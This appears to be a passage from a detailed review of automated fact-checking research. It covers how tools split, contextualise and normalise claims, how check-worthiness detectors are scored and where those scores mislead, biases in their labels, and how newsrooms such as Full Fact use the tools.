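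Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a claim about California's ban on plastic bags can be broken down as far as "California exists". Such fragments can distort scores. Suppose Holt never bought any shares. As a single claim, the accusation scores 0 out of 1. If a tool splits it into "Holt is a minister", "Corvane makes vaccines" and "Holt bought shares in Corvane", the score rises to 2 out of 3, although the accusation is still false. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier research finding that trivial claims inflate scores in this way.

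### How much context should a tool restore?

A statement with too little context may match evidence about something else. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, use the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The claim came from a text about a Swedish footballer, but a search may find another Ann Jansson and seem to confirm it. Adding "the Swedish footballer" prevents this. Also adding her date of birth and club would make the claim harder to verify, because few articles about her mention all of these details.

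Gunjal and Durrett therefore look for the version that identifies the right person or event with as little extra information as possible. Among all rewritten versions m that preserve the original meaning, the best one is

m* = argmax |E(m)|,

where E(m) is the set of documents that fully support m. In other words, a tool should prefer the detail that most documents will confirm. It can't count those documents in advance, so Gunjal and Durrett approximate the rule with two prompts. GPT-4 first considers whether it knows several people with the same name and what kind of detail would distinguish them, such as a profession. It then adds that detail to the claim.

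The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on evidence about the right person.

| Version of the claim | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added context | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| SAFE's rewriting prompt | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
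| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |
| A simple prompt to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |

Any added context helped, but the simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy. The evidence for molecular facts is their better results on unsupported claims and a manual review of 25 claims, a very small sample. In that review, 52% of the molecular facts were clear and had no unnecessary detail, compared with 24% of SAFE's versions and 16% of those from the simple prompt. Even with molecular facts, the system gave the wrong verdict on most of the unsupported claims.

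Adding too much context to a claim can also make it harder to tell which part is wrong. A tool might rewrite the first claim from the invented post as "Dana Holt, who introduced the vaccine mandate, bought shares in Corvane in March 2025". If parliament introduced the mandate, the whole sentence is false, and a fact-checker could reject the share purchase even though it took place. In an experiment with 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers, Gunjal and Durrett found that SAFE's prompt added unnecessary information that could cause this problem in 1.7% of cases, compared with 9.6% for the simple prompt. Even these low rates can matter in a biography, which can contain dozens of claims.

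Metropolitansky and Larson criticise the molecular method for relying on what the model learned in training instead of the text, which can introduce errors. The method also always picks an interpretation, whereas Claimify can leave an ambiguous statement unresolved.

### Rewriting a messy post as one plain claim

A tool can also reduce a post to its central claim instead of making a list. Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov (2023), in *From Chaos to Clarity*, introduced this task as claim normalisation. They collected 6,388 English posts that fact-checkers had examined and used the fact-checkers' one-sentence summaries as reference answers. They then used GPT-3 to find a post's central claim, assess whether it was checkable, probably false, harmful and of public interest, and write it out briefly.

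Five people rated 50 of the results on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.34 for factual consistency and 4.39 for including the necessary context. A simpler prompt scored almost as well (4.26 and 4.38), so the step-by-step instructions probably made little difference.

The 2025 CheckThat! normalisation task used 28,012 posts in 20 languages, seven of which had no training examples. The organisers scored the tools' output with METEOR, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely the wording matches the fact-checker's summary. The best scores were 0.46 for English, 0.63 for Tamil and 0.13 for Korean, which had no training data.

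The team that won in seven of the 13 languages with training data reused the existing summary when a new post closely resembled one in the training data. This is sensible for recurring rumours, but it can't help with new ones.

A summary can use similar wording to the correct one and still change the meaning. One post in the 2023 collection claimed that neither George Floyd nor COVID-19 had ever existed. A fine-tuned model summarised it as "George Floyd died of COVID-19". This summary scored 90.33 on a different similarity measure, almost as high as the 90.98 for the correct summary, "George Floyd and Covid never existed".

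The fact-checkers' summaries are not always faithful either. These three come from the 2023 collection.

| What the post said | The fact-checker's summary | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher aluminium levels in the body "have been linked to" Alzheimer's disease | Cooking in aluminium foil causes it | A link became a cause |
| Parents can add a child of six to "one of" their credit cards | Children of six can be added to all credit cards | One card became all cards |
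| An organisation says that root canals cause cancer, and its members are "monsters" | Having a root canal can cause cancer | The poster's objection disappeared |

The fact-checkers may have had good reasons, since many readers take a link for a cause and a short summary is easier to search for. But the third poster was apparently attacking the claim about root canals, and the summary contains only the claim. A model trained on such examples may learn to drop qualifiers and to attribute claims to people who reject them.

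*AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), a paper by one of the competing teams, describes the task as preserving all factual content and removing opinion. The summaries also conflict with this description. The summary of the aluminium post leaves out the post's mention of osteoporosis. A summary of the minister post such as "Health minister bought shares in vaccine maker a month before mandate" would be easy to search for, but it omits the reporter.

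### When does splitting improve the verdict?

Splitting a claim should make it easier to check because each part needs less evidence, but the results are mixed. *MiniCheck* (2024) split claims into two to four parts and accepted a claim only if a given document supported every part. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, and checking cost two to four times as much. The paper recommends against splitting until it brings a clear benefit.

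*QuanTemp* (2024) reports better results from splitting claims about numbers and dates. The software turned each claim into several questions and searched for evidence on each. This helped most with claims that had conflicting evidence, because a search for the original wording sometimes found incomplete evidence or none. In the MiniCheck experiment, the model already had the relevant document, so splitting couldn't improve the search. *Optimizing Decomposition* cites a finding that splitting helps weak models more than strong ones, which would also explain GPT-4's result.

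Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* that splitting a claim works only if each part comes with its own evidence. They divided 399 complicated rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts. Annotators labelled each part as true, false or unverified and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model then judged the full rumours. In one version of the test, each part came with its own evidence, and in another, all the evidence for the rumour was repeated after every part.

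Splitting a claim into parts clearly improved the verdicts only when each part had its own evidence. When the same evidence was repeated for every part, splitting did not help and often made the verdicts worse, including on two other collections of claims. However, people had selected the evidence sentences for each part by hand, and in the main test the model also received the correct label for each part. A real tool would have to find the evidence and judge the parts by itself.

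When the researchers replaced the correct labels with a model's predictions, mistakenly labelling a part "unverified" did less damage to the final verdict than confidently but wrongly calling it true or false. A tool that can leave a part undecided at least avoids passing on a guess as a fact, which matters because errors can build up from one step to the next. If each of five steps handles 95% of posts correctly and the errors are independent, all five succeed for only 77% of posts (0.95⁵).

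Splitting is attractive because a fact-checker who knows which part of a rumour is false can correct it without disputing the rest. About 81 of the 399 rumours were false, but only about 97 of the 1,169 parts were, so a false rumour had on average at most 1.2 false parts out of roughly three.

Newer tools are designed to control how far they split a claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets explicit limits based on meaning to prevent excessive splitting. The tool in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) often failed to split claims with several parts and accepted them when the evidence supported only some of the parts.

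### Should software add the implied claim?

Splitting the post more accurately would not recover the accusation against the minister. Under MiniCheck's rule, the post would count as supported if all three events took place. A fact-checker who published that verdict might make readers more suspicious of the minister, even though nobody had checked the accusation.

Some fact-checkers write out what a post implies. One post in the 2025 competition data says that decades of research have produced no vaccine for HIV, cancer or the common cold, then asks, "Less than a year for a Covid vaccine?" The fact-checker's summary says that vaccines for those diseases "should deter you from getting the Covid-19 vaccine". This conveys the post's purpose but misstates its argument, which was about the lack of such vaccines. The summary is also advice, so nobody can check it as written. "The COVID-19 vaccine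 was developed too quickly to be safe" would have been closer to the post and easier to test.

Claimify takes the opposite approach. Its instructions list "This implies that John Smith is a courageous person" as an example of unverifiable content, so it may discard an interpretation even if the speaker states it openly.

Akhter and colleagues describe ClaimDecomp, a 2022 dataset that breaks claims from PolitiFact into questions. Some questions follow from a claim's wording, while others come from the journalists' written justification and cover what the claim implies. A tool that processes a new post has no similar justification to draw on, because the journalists wrote theirs after researching the claim.

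Adding implied claims would let fact-checkers address accusations that are now left off the list, but the software could misinterpret what the poster meant. The poster might believe that Holt acted corruptly, that Reed's employer wanted to please the government, or only that ministers should not own such shares. And if a tool looks for hidden accusations in every post, it will probably find some that aren't there. Most of the models that Yi tested rarely recognised when a message was not misleading.

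A tool could reduce this risk by listing the implication separately, marking it as inferred and phrasing it as questions instead of attributing it to the poster. Claimify's square brackets already do something similar for missing context. For the invented post, the questions might be:

- Did Holt take part in the decision on the mandate?
- Did Holt still own the shares in April?
- Who dismissed Reed, and what reason did they give?

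A fact-checker can investigate these questions without establishing what the poster meant. If Holt had no part in the decision and Reed's newspaper closed in May, the suspicion loses most of its basis, although all three original claims remain true. If Holt pushed for the mandate while holding the shares, Holt had a conflict of interest, even if nobody can prove the motive. These questions take longer to answer than the original claims take to check, so an editor would still have to decide whether the post deserves the extra work.

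## How accurate are the tools, and what do their scores leave out?

Developers of software that flags posts worth checking sometimes report that it is right more than nine times out of ten, but a newsroom that installs it may get much worse results. The score depends on which texts the developers tested it on, how many of those were worth checking, and who decided which ones were.

### MultiCW

In February 2026, Hyben and colleagues published MultiCW, one of the largest tests of these tools. It contains 123,722 texts in 16 languages, split almost equally between formal and informal writing, and between check-worthy and not check-worthy. They fine-tuned three models on 70% of the texts and tested them on 18,444 others. They also tested the models on 27,761 texts in Italian, Macedonian, Burmese and Dutch, four languages missing from the training data. The table shows how often each model chose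 the right label, compared with the half that guessing would get right.

| Model | All texts | Formal | Informal | Four new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 92.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| XLM-R | 91.8% | 96.6% | 87.2% | 81.3% |
| LESA | 79% | 88% | 70% | 73% |

The first two are fairly small multilingual language models, and LESA is an older design that relies partly on grammatical features. On informal texts, most of the models' mistakes were failures to flag claims that the writer had implied or made sarcastically. On formal texts, they tended to flag trivial facts. A newsroom that looks for rumours on social media deals mainly with informal writing, so 87.5% is a better guide for it than 92.3%.

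Hyben and colleagues also gave 15 language models written instructions but no training examples. The best, Nemotron-4 340B, was right 79% of the time, and the smallest did little better than guessing. Compared with a short prompt, a ten-step prompt raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy from 59% to 75% but lowered GPT-4.1's from 73% to 65%.

The instructions may also explain part of the gap between 79% and 92%. The ten-step prompt says a text is probably check-worthy if it concerns a subject such as healthcare or politics, or if it cites no evidence. An encyclopaedia's sentence about a health minister could easily meet both conditions, but MultiCW labels all its encyclopaedia sentences as not check-worthy. The fine-tuned models could learn this from 86,185 training examples, while the prompted models had no way to learn it.

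### Did the models learn to recognise the source?

Hyben and colleagues added the encyclopaedia sentences because the collections they combined had no formal texts labelled as not check-worthy. They used software to list the people, places and organisations named in the existing texts, then took sentences from the Wikipedia articles about them. Because they regarded Wikipedia as common knowledge, they labelled all these sentences not check-worthy. The formal check-worthy examples came largely from fact-checking articles.

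A model could therefore do well on the formal half by learning to tell encyclopaedia text from fact-check text, without learning which claims matter to the public. This is an inference from how the researchers built the dataset, not one of their findings. Looking up the same names should have kept the two groups similar in subject, but it doesn't control for style. The results in new languages can't rule out the problem, because the researchers built the dataset for those languages in much the same way.

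One way to find out would be to rewrite false rumours in the style of an encyclopaedia and see whether the model still flags them. Another would be to test it on news sentences that fact-checkers had read and decided not to check. A third could use the "citation needed" statements that Wright and Augenstein treated as check-worthy but MultiCW would label not check-worthy.

The informal half may contain a similar clue. In 11 of the 16 languages, the original collections had no informal texts that were not check-worthy, so the researchers used machine translations of English ones. Three of these languages, Portuguese, French and German, had more than enough original posts for the check-worthy group, so a model could separate the two groups partly by whether a text reads like a translation. The fine-tuned models were most accurate in these three languages (96–98%) and least accurate in Arabic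 (80–81%), which had original posts in both groups.

That pattern is suggestive but has exceptions. Polish also had enough original check-worthy posts and translated posts among those that were not check-worthy, but accuracy in the Slavic and Central European languages was only 90–95%. Hyben and colleagues think the differences reflect how people express claims in each language, and say their checks found little bias from translation.

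### Newer language models

The language models in MultiCW are several generations old. The most recent models with published scores on this task appear to be GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, though stronger models have since replaced both. In *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, Amatya, V and Setty (2026) tested these two models on 2,740 sentences from the 2016 American presidential debates, using ClaimBuster's labels, and on 317 English sentences from CheckThat! 2024. Each prompt included six examples. The researchers also tested a fine-tuned version of XLM-R that a start-up already uses commercially. Two of the three researchers work at Factiverse, a fact-checking company.

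| Model | Debates, both classes | Debates, check-worthy only | CheckThat!, both classes | CheckThat!, check-worthy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-R | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The columns for both classes give a weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. Only 26.5% of the debate sentences are check-worthy, so this score mostly reflects how well a model recognises the other sentences. Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 0.905 on sentences that were not check-worthy and 0.631 on those that were, so its weighted F1 was 0.735 × 0.905 + 0.265 × 0.631 = 0.83. The 0.631 matters more to a fact-checker, who needs to find the check-worthy sentences.

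On the debate sentences, the large prompted models beat the fine-tuned one, the opposite of the MultiCW result. They are newer and were given examples, which probably explains some of the reversal. The debate sentences also all come from the same kind of source, whatever their label, so a fine-tuned model can't gain an advantage by recognising where a text came from.

GPT-5.2 scored 0.69 on check-worthy debate sentences, about the same as ClaimBuster's software in 2017. The comparison is rough, because the test sentences were different and the software had trained on thousands of ClaimBuster's labels. Still, language models have improved greatly since 2017, and the gain would probably be larger if their understanding of English were the main obstacle.

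### When few posts are worth checking

Half the texts in MultiCW are check-worthy. Hyben and colleagues balanced the dataset to compare models under controlled conditions, and they acknowledge that real collections are less even. This difference has a large effect on precision.

Suppose a newsroom monitors 1,000 posts, of which 50 are check-worthy, and its tool correctly classifies 88% of each group, roughly mDeBERTa's accuracy on informal text. The tool finds 44 of the 50 check-worthy posts, but it also wrongly flags 12% of the other 950, or 114 posts. Of the 158 flagged posts, 44 are check-worthy, a precision of 28%. If half of the 1,000 posts were check-worthy, the same tool would find 440 of them and wrongly flag 60 others, for a precision of 88%.

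| Share of posts that are check-worthy | Precision of the same tool |
|---|---|
| 50% | 88% |
| 25% | 71% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 3% | 18% |

In realistic data, only a small share of sentences are check-worthy. Allein and Moens report that 282 of the 8,946 sentences in the 2018 CheckThat! data, or about 3%, were labeled check-worthy. In TATHYA, a collection of debates and a speech from the 2016 American campaign, the figure was 967 out of 15,735 (6%). Software from the same project had a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.19 on the presidential debates. The labels in both collections came from published fact checks, which miss many claims, so the true shares are probably higher.

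In the example with 50 check-worthy posts, if the tool still found 44 of them, it could raise only 11 false alarms to reach a precision of 80%. It would have to classify 98.8% of the posts that are not worth checking correctly. Better models may achieve this, but improving from 88% to 92% on a balanced test would not be nearly enough.

A tool with a precision of 28% can still be useful. A fact-checker who reads only the 158 flagged posts skips 842 others and misses six that deserved attention. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to reject a false alarm. It may take seconds if the post is about someone's lunch, but much longer if the fact-checker has to find out who is speaking.

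Ranking the posts also helps when time is limited, because a tool's most confident choices are usually its best. In *WorthIt*, Daffara, Ramponi and Tonelli (2025) built a collection of 2,160 Italian tweets about migration, climate change and public health. Their best model had a precision of 0.70 when it flagged posts without ranking them. Of the 25 posts that the fine-tuned models ranked highest in each test, an average of 90–95% were check-worthy, compared with 80–85% of the top 100.

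However, about a third of the posts in WorthIt are check-worthy. The researchers chose the ten most liked and shared posts on each subject in each month, and popular posts may be more likely to deserve a check than others. Each test used about 432 posts. If only 5% had been check-worthy, even a perfect ranking could not have filled the first 25 places with check-worthy posts, because there would have been only about 22.

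### New topics

Fact-checkers often need help most when a new subject appears. MultiCW's extra set contains new languages but a similar mix of topics, with politics and health most common, so it doesn't show how well tools handle new topics. Abumansour and Zubiaga (2023) tested this in *Check-worthy claim detection across topics for automated fact-checking*. They divided 8,100 Arabic tweets from CheckThat! into 14 topics. For each topic, they trained a model on the other 13 and had it rank the tweets on that topic.

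They measured the results with mean average precision, which is based on the precision at each check-worthy tweet in the ranked list, averaged over those tweets. A list with all the check-worthy tweets at the top scores 1. The average over the 14 topics was 0.55, but scores ranged from 0.25 for tweets about feminists to 0.75 for those about Turkey's intervention in Syria. Abumansour and Zubiaga attribute this partly to the training data, which covered other conflicts, such as those in Yemen and Libya, but included little that resembled the debate about feminists.

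Part of the difference comes from how common check-worthy tweets were. They made up only 5% of the tweets about feminists, so a random ranking would have scored roughly 0.05, and the model scored about five times that. More than half of the tweets about Turkey's intervention were check-worthy, so a random ranking would have scored over 0.5, and the model's 0.75 was at most one and a half times that. The raw scores may therefore overstate how much the model learned about the intervention and understate how much it learned about feminists.

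The flags show a similar pattern. On the feminist tweets, the model had a precision of 0.12 and a recall of 0.31, which makes it nearly useless. On a topic about boycotts of Qatar, where 3% of tweets were check-worthy, precision was 0.24 but recall was 1.00. A fact-checker would have read about four flagged tweets to find each check-worthy one, instead of about 33 without the tool. The test included only about nine check-worthy tweets on this topic, so the perfect recall may be partly luck.

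Labelling 200 tweets on the new topic raised the average score from 0.55 to 0.65. For tweets about normalising relations between Sudan and Israel, the score rose from 0.56 to 0.85. Adding artificial variations of the 200 tweets, for example by replacing some of the words, raised the average by only another 0.01 and eliminated the gain for tweets about the Bidoon, a stateless group in Kuwait. A newsroom could probably label 200 posts in a day or two, but a rumour may already have spread by then.

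### Can a tool correct its own bias?

Some models repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. Gemma 3 4B, one of the small models that Amatya and colleagues tested, flagged 66% of the debate sentences, although only 26.5% were check-worthy. Its recall was 0.90, but its precision was 0.36. A company can run small models cheaply on every incoming sentence, so the researchers looked for a way to correct such errors without retraining.

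Their method compares a new sentence with the most similar ones that people have already labelled:

corrected score = model's score + average of (label − model's score) over the k nearest labelled sentences.

Check-worthy sentences are labelled 1 and the rest 0. Suppose the model gives a score of 0.8 to a campaign slogan, which is not check-worthy. The three most similar labelled sentences are also labelled 0, but the model gave them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Those scores are too high by 0.8 on average, so the tool subtracts 0.8 from the slogan's score, which leaves 0. The tool flags a sentence if its corrected score is above 0.5, so it doesn't flag the slogan.

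With ten neighbours, the correction raised Gemma's weighted F1 on the debates from 0.57 to 0.76. Its F1 on check-worthy sentences rose much less, from 0.52 to 0.57. Most of Gemma's gain came from flagging fewer unimportant sentences. Claude Opus 4.6's F1 on check-worthy sentences rose from 0.63 to 0.72.

For the weakest models, the corrected scores depend almost entirely on the labelled neighbours. If a model gives every sentence the same score, that score cancels out in the formula, and only the neighbours' average label is left. Amatya and colleagues got a weighted F1 of 0.71 on the debates using only the neighbours' labels, without any language model. That is better than Gemma's uncorrected result and not far below its corrected one.

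Relying on neighbours can also introduce errors. The method correctly raised the score for "President Obama said you keep your doctor, you keep your plan", which Gemma had scored at 0.10. But it lowered the score for "I have no loans from Russia" from 0.30 to −0.33, although annotators had labelled that sentence check-worthy. Similar sentences can differ greatly in importance, depending on who says them and when.

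Ideally, a tool would also report how uncertain each score is. Amatya and colleagues calculated a range around each corrected score that should have covered the right answer 95% of the time. It did so for only 47–69% of sentences, depending on the test and the number of neighbours, and for as few as 33% of the check-worthy ones in the debates. Coverage fell as the number of neighbours rose, probably because the formula measures uncertainty about the neighbours' average error. That uncertainty shrinks with more neighbours, but uncertainty about a single new sentence does not. The researchers advise treating the ranges only as a relative guide to which answers are less certain.

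### Whose priorities do the tools follow?

A tool that imitates a newsroom's choices, as ClaimRank does, may reproduce any political slant in them. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) reports asymmetries in how American fact-checking organisations pick up false statements that mention political elites.

The labels can also be uneven between speakers. Allein and Moens counted them in the data for the 2019 CheckThat! competition, which relied on FactCheck.org's choices. Donald Trump spoke 44% of the sentences but received 69% of the check-worthy labels. About 3.8% of his sentences were labelled check-worthy, compared with 2.4% of Hillary Clinton's, 3.0% of Ted Cruz's and 0.6% of John Kasich's. Cruz and Kasich are both Republicans, so party alone does not explain the differences.

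Trump may have made more doubtful claims, or FactCheck.org may have given him more attention. Either way, a model trained on these sentences might learn to treat his favourite words as a sign of check-worthiness. Uneven labels do not prove that a finished tool is biased towards a party. Attributing identical claims to politicians of different parties and comparing the scores would test this directly.

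*Diverse, but Divisive* (Neumann, Lee and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of claims about abortion are much closer to men's than to women's. The researchers collected 160 claims that fact-checkers had examined, then asked 27 American crowd workers and the model how likely each claim was to harm some groups more than others, on a scale from 1 to 6. On the abortion claims, after the researchers adjusted for different uses of the scale, the model's average squared distance was 0.86 from the men's ratings and 2.16 from the women's. A second wording of the prompt gave 0.57 and 1.69.

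On most other topics, the model was about equally close to men and women. Asking it to answer as a man or as a woman did not solve the problem, because it then exaggerated the differences between the two groups, even on topics such as health and science, where the workers largely agreed. A newsroom could not rely on such prompts to find out what a particular group is concerned about.

These results are tentative. Women provided only 61 of the 180 ratings on abortion claims, and the statistical test treated the ratings as independent, although the same few people gave many of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also very old now. Newer models may behave differently, but their assessments of harm may not be neutral.

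Neumann and Wolczynski (2023), in *Does AI-Assisted Fact-Checking Disproportionately Benefit Majority Groups Online?*, simulated fact-checking on part of a real network of Twitter followers to study who benefits. They divided the users into a large majority, a minority and a small group of experts. One topic mattered more to the majority and another to the minority. Simulated users spread true and false claims, and a program chose some of these claims for fact-checking. Claims that a fact-checker found false disappeared from the network. The researchers then measured how much less misinformation reached each group, giving more weight to topics that mattered to that group.

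The majority benefited 1.3 to 1.9 times as much as the minority under every arrangement. Including equal numbers of popular claims from each community in the training data helped everyone, but the majority gained most, and the ratio rose from 1.33 to 1.86. The gap narrowed when fact-checkers checked the highest-ranked claims within each topic instead of the highest-ranked claims overall. This lowered the ratio from 1.94 to 1.32, but it also reduced the average benefit for the whole network by about a sixth.

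Neumann and Wolczynski say that their results can help rank the options but not predict the size of real effects. In their simulation, users label claims as worth checking or not, and under the printed formula, those most inclined to believe false claims are also the most likely to select them for checking. It is puzzling, then, that labels from the expert group worked best. The formula may be a misprint, but until this is resolved, the findings about who should label the claims are hard to trust. The suggestion to choose claims within each topic is easier to defend, because it follows from simple reasoning. A single ranking that takes popularity into account will tend to favour whatever concerns the largest group.

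### What better models could not fix

Some weaknesses, including missed sarcasm and poor results on unfamiliar topics, should shrink as models improve. Others may need only better programming. Daffara and colleagues asked four small language models first whether a post was factual and verifiable, then whether it was check-worthy. In 13–30% of cases, the models called a post check-worthy after labelling it non-factual. A developer could prevent this by having the software discard posts labelled non-factual before the second question.

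Disagreement among people is harder to remove. Two experts labelled all 2,160 posts in WorthIt and met after each round to correct careless mistakes, but kept their labels when they really disagreed. One considered 1,011 posts probably or definitely check-worthy and the other 784, with 739 on both lists. If one expert's list were a tool's output and the other's were the correct answers, the tool would have an F1 of 2 × 739 / (1,011 + 784) = 0.82.

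Daffara and colleagues' best model had an F1 of 0.75, but it is closer to human performance than that score makes it appear. The researchers counted a post as check-worthy only if both experts did, so a model lost points for flagging any of the 317 posts that only one expert wanted checked. Counting those posts would have raised the share of check-worthy posts from 34% to 49%. A better model could imitate either expert more closely, but it could not determine which expert was right.

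Clearer definitions might reduce the disagreement. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators used written guidelines to rate the importance of claims in chatbots' answers. When two more people independently labelled 50 of these claims, all three sets of labels matched for 96% of them. However, the sample is small and the figure is not corrected for chance. Newsrooms might also find it harder to agree, because a claim's importance to the public may be harder to judge than its importance in an answer to a given question.

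The choice of annotators also affects the labels. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) attributes some missing check-worthy labels to differences in annotators' background and expertise. The two experts in *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* found many missing labels in political speeches but mostly agreed with the labels for tweets and Wikipedia sentences. The paper concludes that such inconsistencies make it hard to train a general model on the text and its context alone.

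Labels also go out of date. Allein and Moens point out that ClaimBuster's annotators marked claims by recent presidential candidates as check-worthy more often than claims by earlier ones. A model that can search the news could keep up with events better than one with fixed training data, but somebody would still have to decide how much weight to give the news.

Labels based on published fact checks have another flaw. FactCheck.org doesn't publish a check if the speaker can back up the claim, so such claims count as not check-worthy in the CheckThat! data for 2018 and 2019. A model trained on these labels has to predict from the wording which claims the speaker could support.

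Finally, a yes-or-no label groups very different texts together. Ocampo and colleagues used three classes, in which the forum post about driving out other races is non-factual and a racist anecdote about a holiday in South Africa is factual but unimportant. MultiCW's yes-or-no label would mark both as not check-worthy, along with a statement of a shop's closing time. Even if a model predicted this label perfectly, a moderator couldn't tell from it that two of the three texts are hateful.

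Merging classes can make a tool look better. Ocampo and colleagues compared 12 openly available language models with a human annotator, who sorted claims into three classes. The best model, OLMo2-32B, chose the same class as the annotator for 58–59% of claims, with a kappa of 0.37. When the researchers merged the two classes that were not check-worthy, kappa rose to 0.48, just as agreement among Full Fact's volunteers rose when the team merged categories. For claims from hateful messages, kappa rose only from 0.35 to 0.38, so the models also had trouble deciding which of those claims deserved a check.

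Labels for individual claims can help with moderation too. Ocampo and colleagues found that messages containing check-worthy claims were more hateful and harassing than others. Giving large language models the check-worthiness labels along with the messages improved their hate speech detection by an average of 0.15 in F1.

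## What happens when fact-checkers use these tools?

Test scores can't show whether a tool changes how a newsroom works. Full Fact was the first independent fact-checking charity to develop its own claim detector. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues hoped it would let fact-checkers follow more media and choose better what to check each day.

Full Fact used the detector to highlight claims in live transcripts of political programmes. In four sessions, it reportedly flagged every claim that staff had marked by hand, but this result means little without a count of false alarms. Staff still watched whole programmes and judged for themselves which claims were important, which limited the time the tool could save. It was more useful for programmes that nobody would otherwise have watched.

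### Full Fact's tools today

*Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) describes four jobs that software could help with: finding claims worth checking, recognising claims that somebody has already checked, retrieving evidence and verifying the claim. Full Fact, where David Corney is a data scientist, concentrates on the first two.

According to Full Fact, more than 40 fact-checking organisations in 30 countries use its tools every day, in three languages, under a paid licence. Each organisation chooses which news sites, television channels, podcasts and social media pages to monitor. The software turns everything into text and splits it into sentences. A fine-tuned BERT model then labels the types of claim, and users can filter the results by topic.

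On a typical weekday, the tools process about a third of a million sentences, and labelling narrows these to tens of thousands. If the 40 organisations shared the total equally, each would start with about 8,000 sentences and have between 250 and 2,500 left. That is still far more than a newsroom can check, so most of the selection happens after labelling.

The definition of a useful claim has also changed. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues counted predictions as claims, but the current software removes them because fact-checkers cannot verify them. This leaves users with far fewer uncheckable claims to look through, but it may also hide a misquoted forecast, which a fact-checker could correct the same day.

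The tools also look for repeats of claims that Full Fact has already checked. When several MPs repeated a misleading claim about migrant numbers, the software found the repeats, and staff asked the MPs to correct the record. Full Fact now uses generative AI for this matching because it needs far fewer examples than the previous model and is therefore easier to adapt to new languages. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* explains that the charity asks such models who is claiming what, or whether two claims mean the same, but never whether a claim is true. The text contains the answers to the first two questions, but answering the third requires knowledge of the world.

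There is some evidence that the tools change what newsrooms do. After Full Fact introduced them to 25 Arabic-speaking organisations, many began to monitor live events for the first time, a clear change in how they work. The organisations have published more than 200 fact checks of claims they found with the tools. However, Full Fact sells the software, and the figure doesn't show what they would have checked without it.

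Other organisations have made larger claims. *What is the future of automated fact-checking?* (Abels, 2022) reports on a panel where speakers credited Claim Hunter, a tool from the Spanish organisation Newtral, with saving 90% of the time spent monitoring politicians. The figure did not come from an experiment, and it covers only monitoring. The panel also named obstacles, including poor transcription, language and a lack of funding.

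### What fact-checkers value, and what puts them off

For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checking professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Six used AI to monitor social media or find claims. They mentioned Full Fact's live tool, Logically Accelerate, Rolli and CrowdTangle. Meta shut down CrowdTangle that August and replaced it with its Content Library.

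The interviewees were mostly positive about these tools, which helped them find possible claims sooner, reduced the work of following several channels and showed them claims they might have missed. They did not much mind the tools' mistakes, since they could compare several tools and the stakes at this stage seemed low.

That attitude makes sense for false alarms, which a fact-checker can see and dismiss. Missed claims are harder to notice because they never appear on the screen. Using several tools helps only if they miss different claims, so it won't help much if they have all learned to favour statistics.

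Most interviewees had given little thought to how the tools choose claims, but some had formed what Warren and colleagues call folk theories. An investigative journalist in Nigeria had watched which sentences Full Fact's tool picked out of live debates and concluded that it responded to figures and to superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest".

This theory fits Full Fact's tests, in which an early version of the tool was much better at finding claims about quantities than claims about causes. A user who believes the theory might listen more closely for causal claims, a sensible way to make up for the tool's weakness. But debates are full of figures and superlatives, so a user could easily notice them among the flagged sentences even if the software were responding to something else.

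Cost kept some people from using the tools they wanted. Warren and colleagues report that it played a key role for four participants, from Poland, Nigeria and India. The Nigerian journalist's organisation could no longer afford the premium features of some live-debate tools and relied on free ones. Three participants also preferred free tools because readers could use them to repeat a check. This is a good reason to choose a free image detector, but it matters less for claim detection, since readers can verify a fact check without knowing how the newsroom found the claim.

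Language was another barrier. Five interviewees who worked with languages other than English found many tools less reliable, and the Nigerian journalist said that most did not recognize speech in African accents. A claim detector for live speech depends on the transcript, so it can miss a claim if the transcription software gets a single number wrong.

In the earlier interview studies that Warren and colleagues review, fact-checkers generally doubted that software could handle complicated claims. The ten interviewees had similar doubts but were willing to use AI for technical jobs, such as working out where a photograph was taken or extracting facts from a long document. A Ukrainian journalist thought AI could perhaps verify images, but that a manipulated quote needed a person who knew the social and cultural background. Several participants had received wrong answers from chatbots when looking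 for evidence. These experiences date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better on many of the same questions.

The interviewees also wanted explanations they could check. One received a 20-page academic paper on deep learning explaining a claim-detection tool and could not understand it. This journalist would have preferred a short account of which posts the software searched and which keywords it used. Confidence scores did not help much either. One fact-checker asked what the difference between scores of 65 and 74 meant, and another wanted the reason for the doubt, such as a report's author often having to retract papers.

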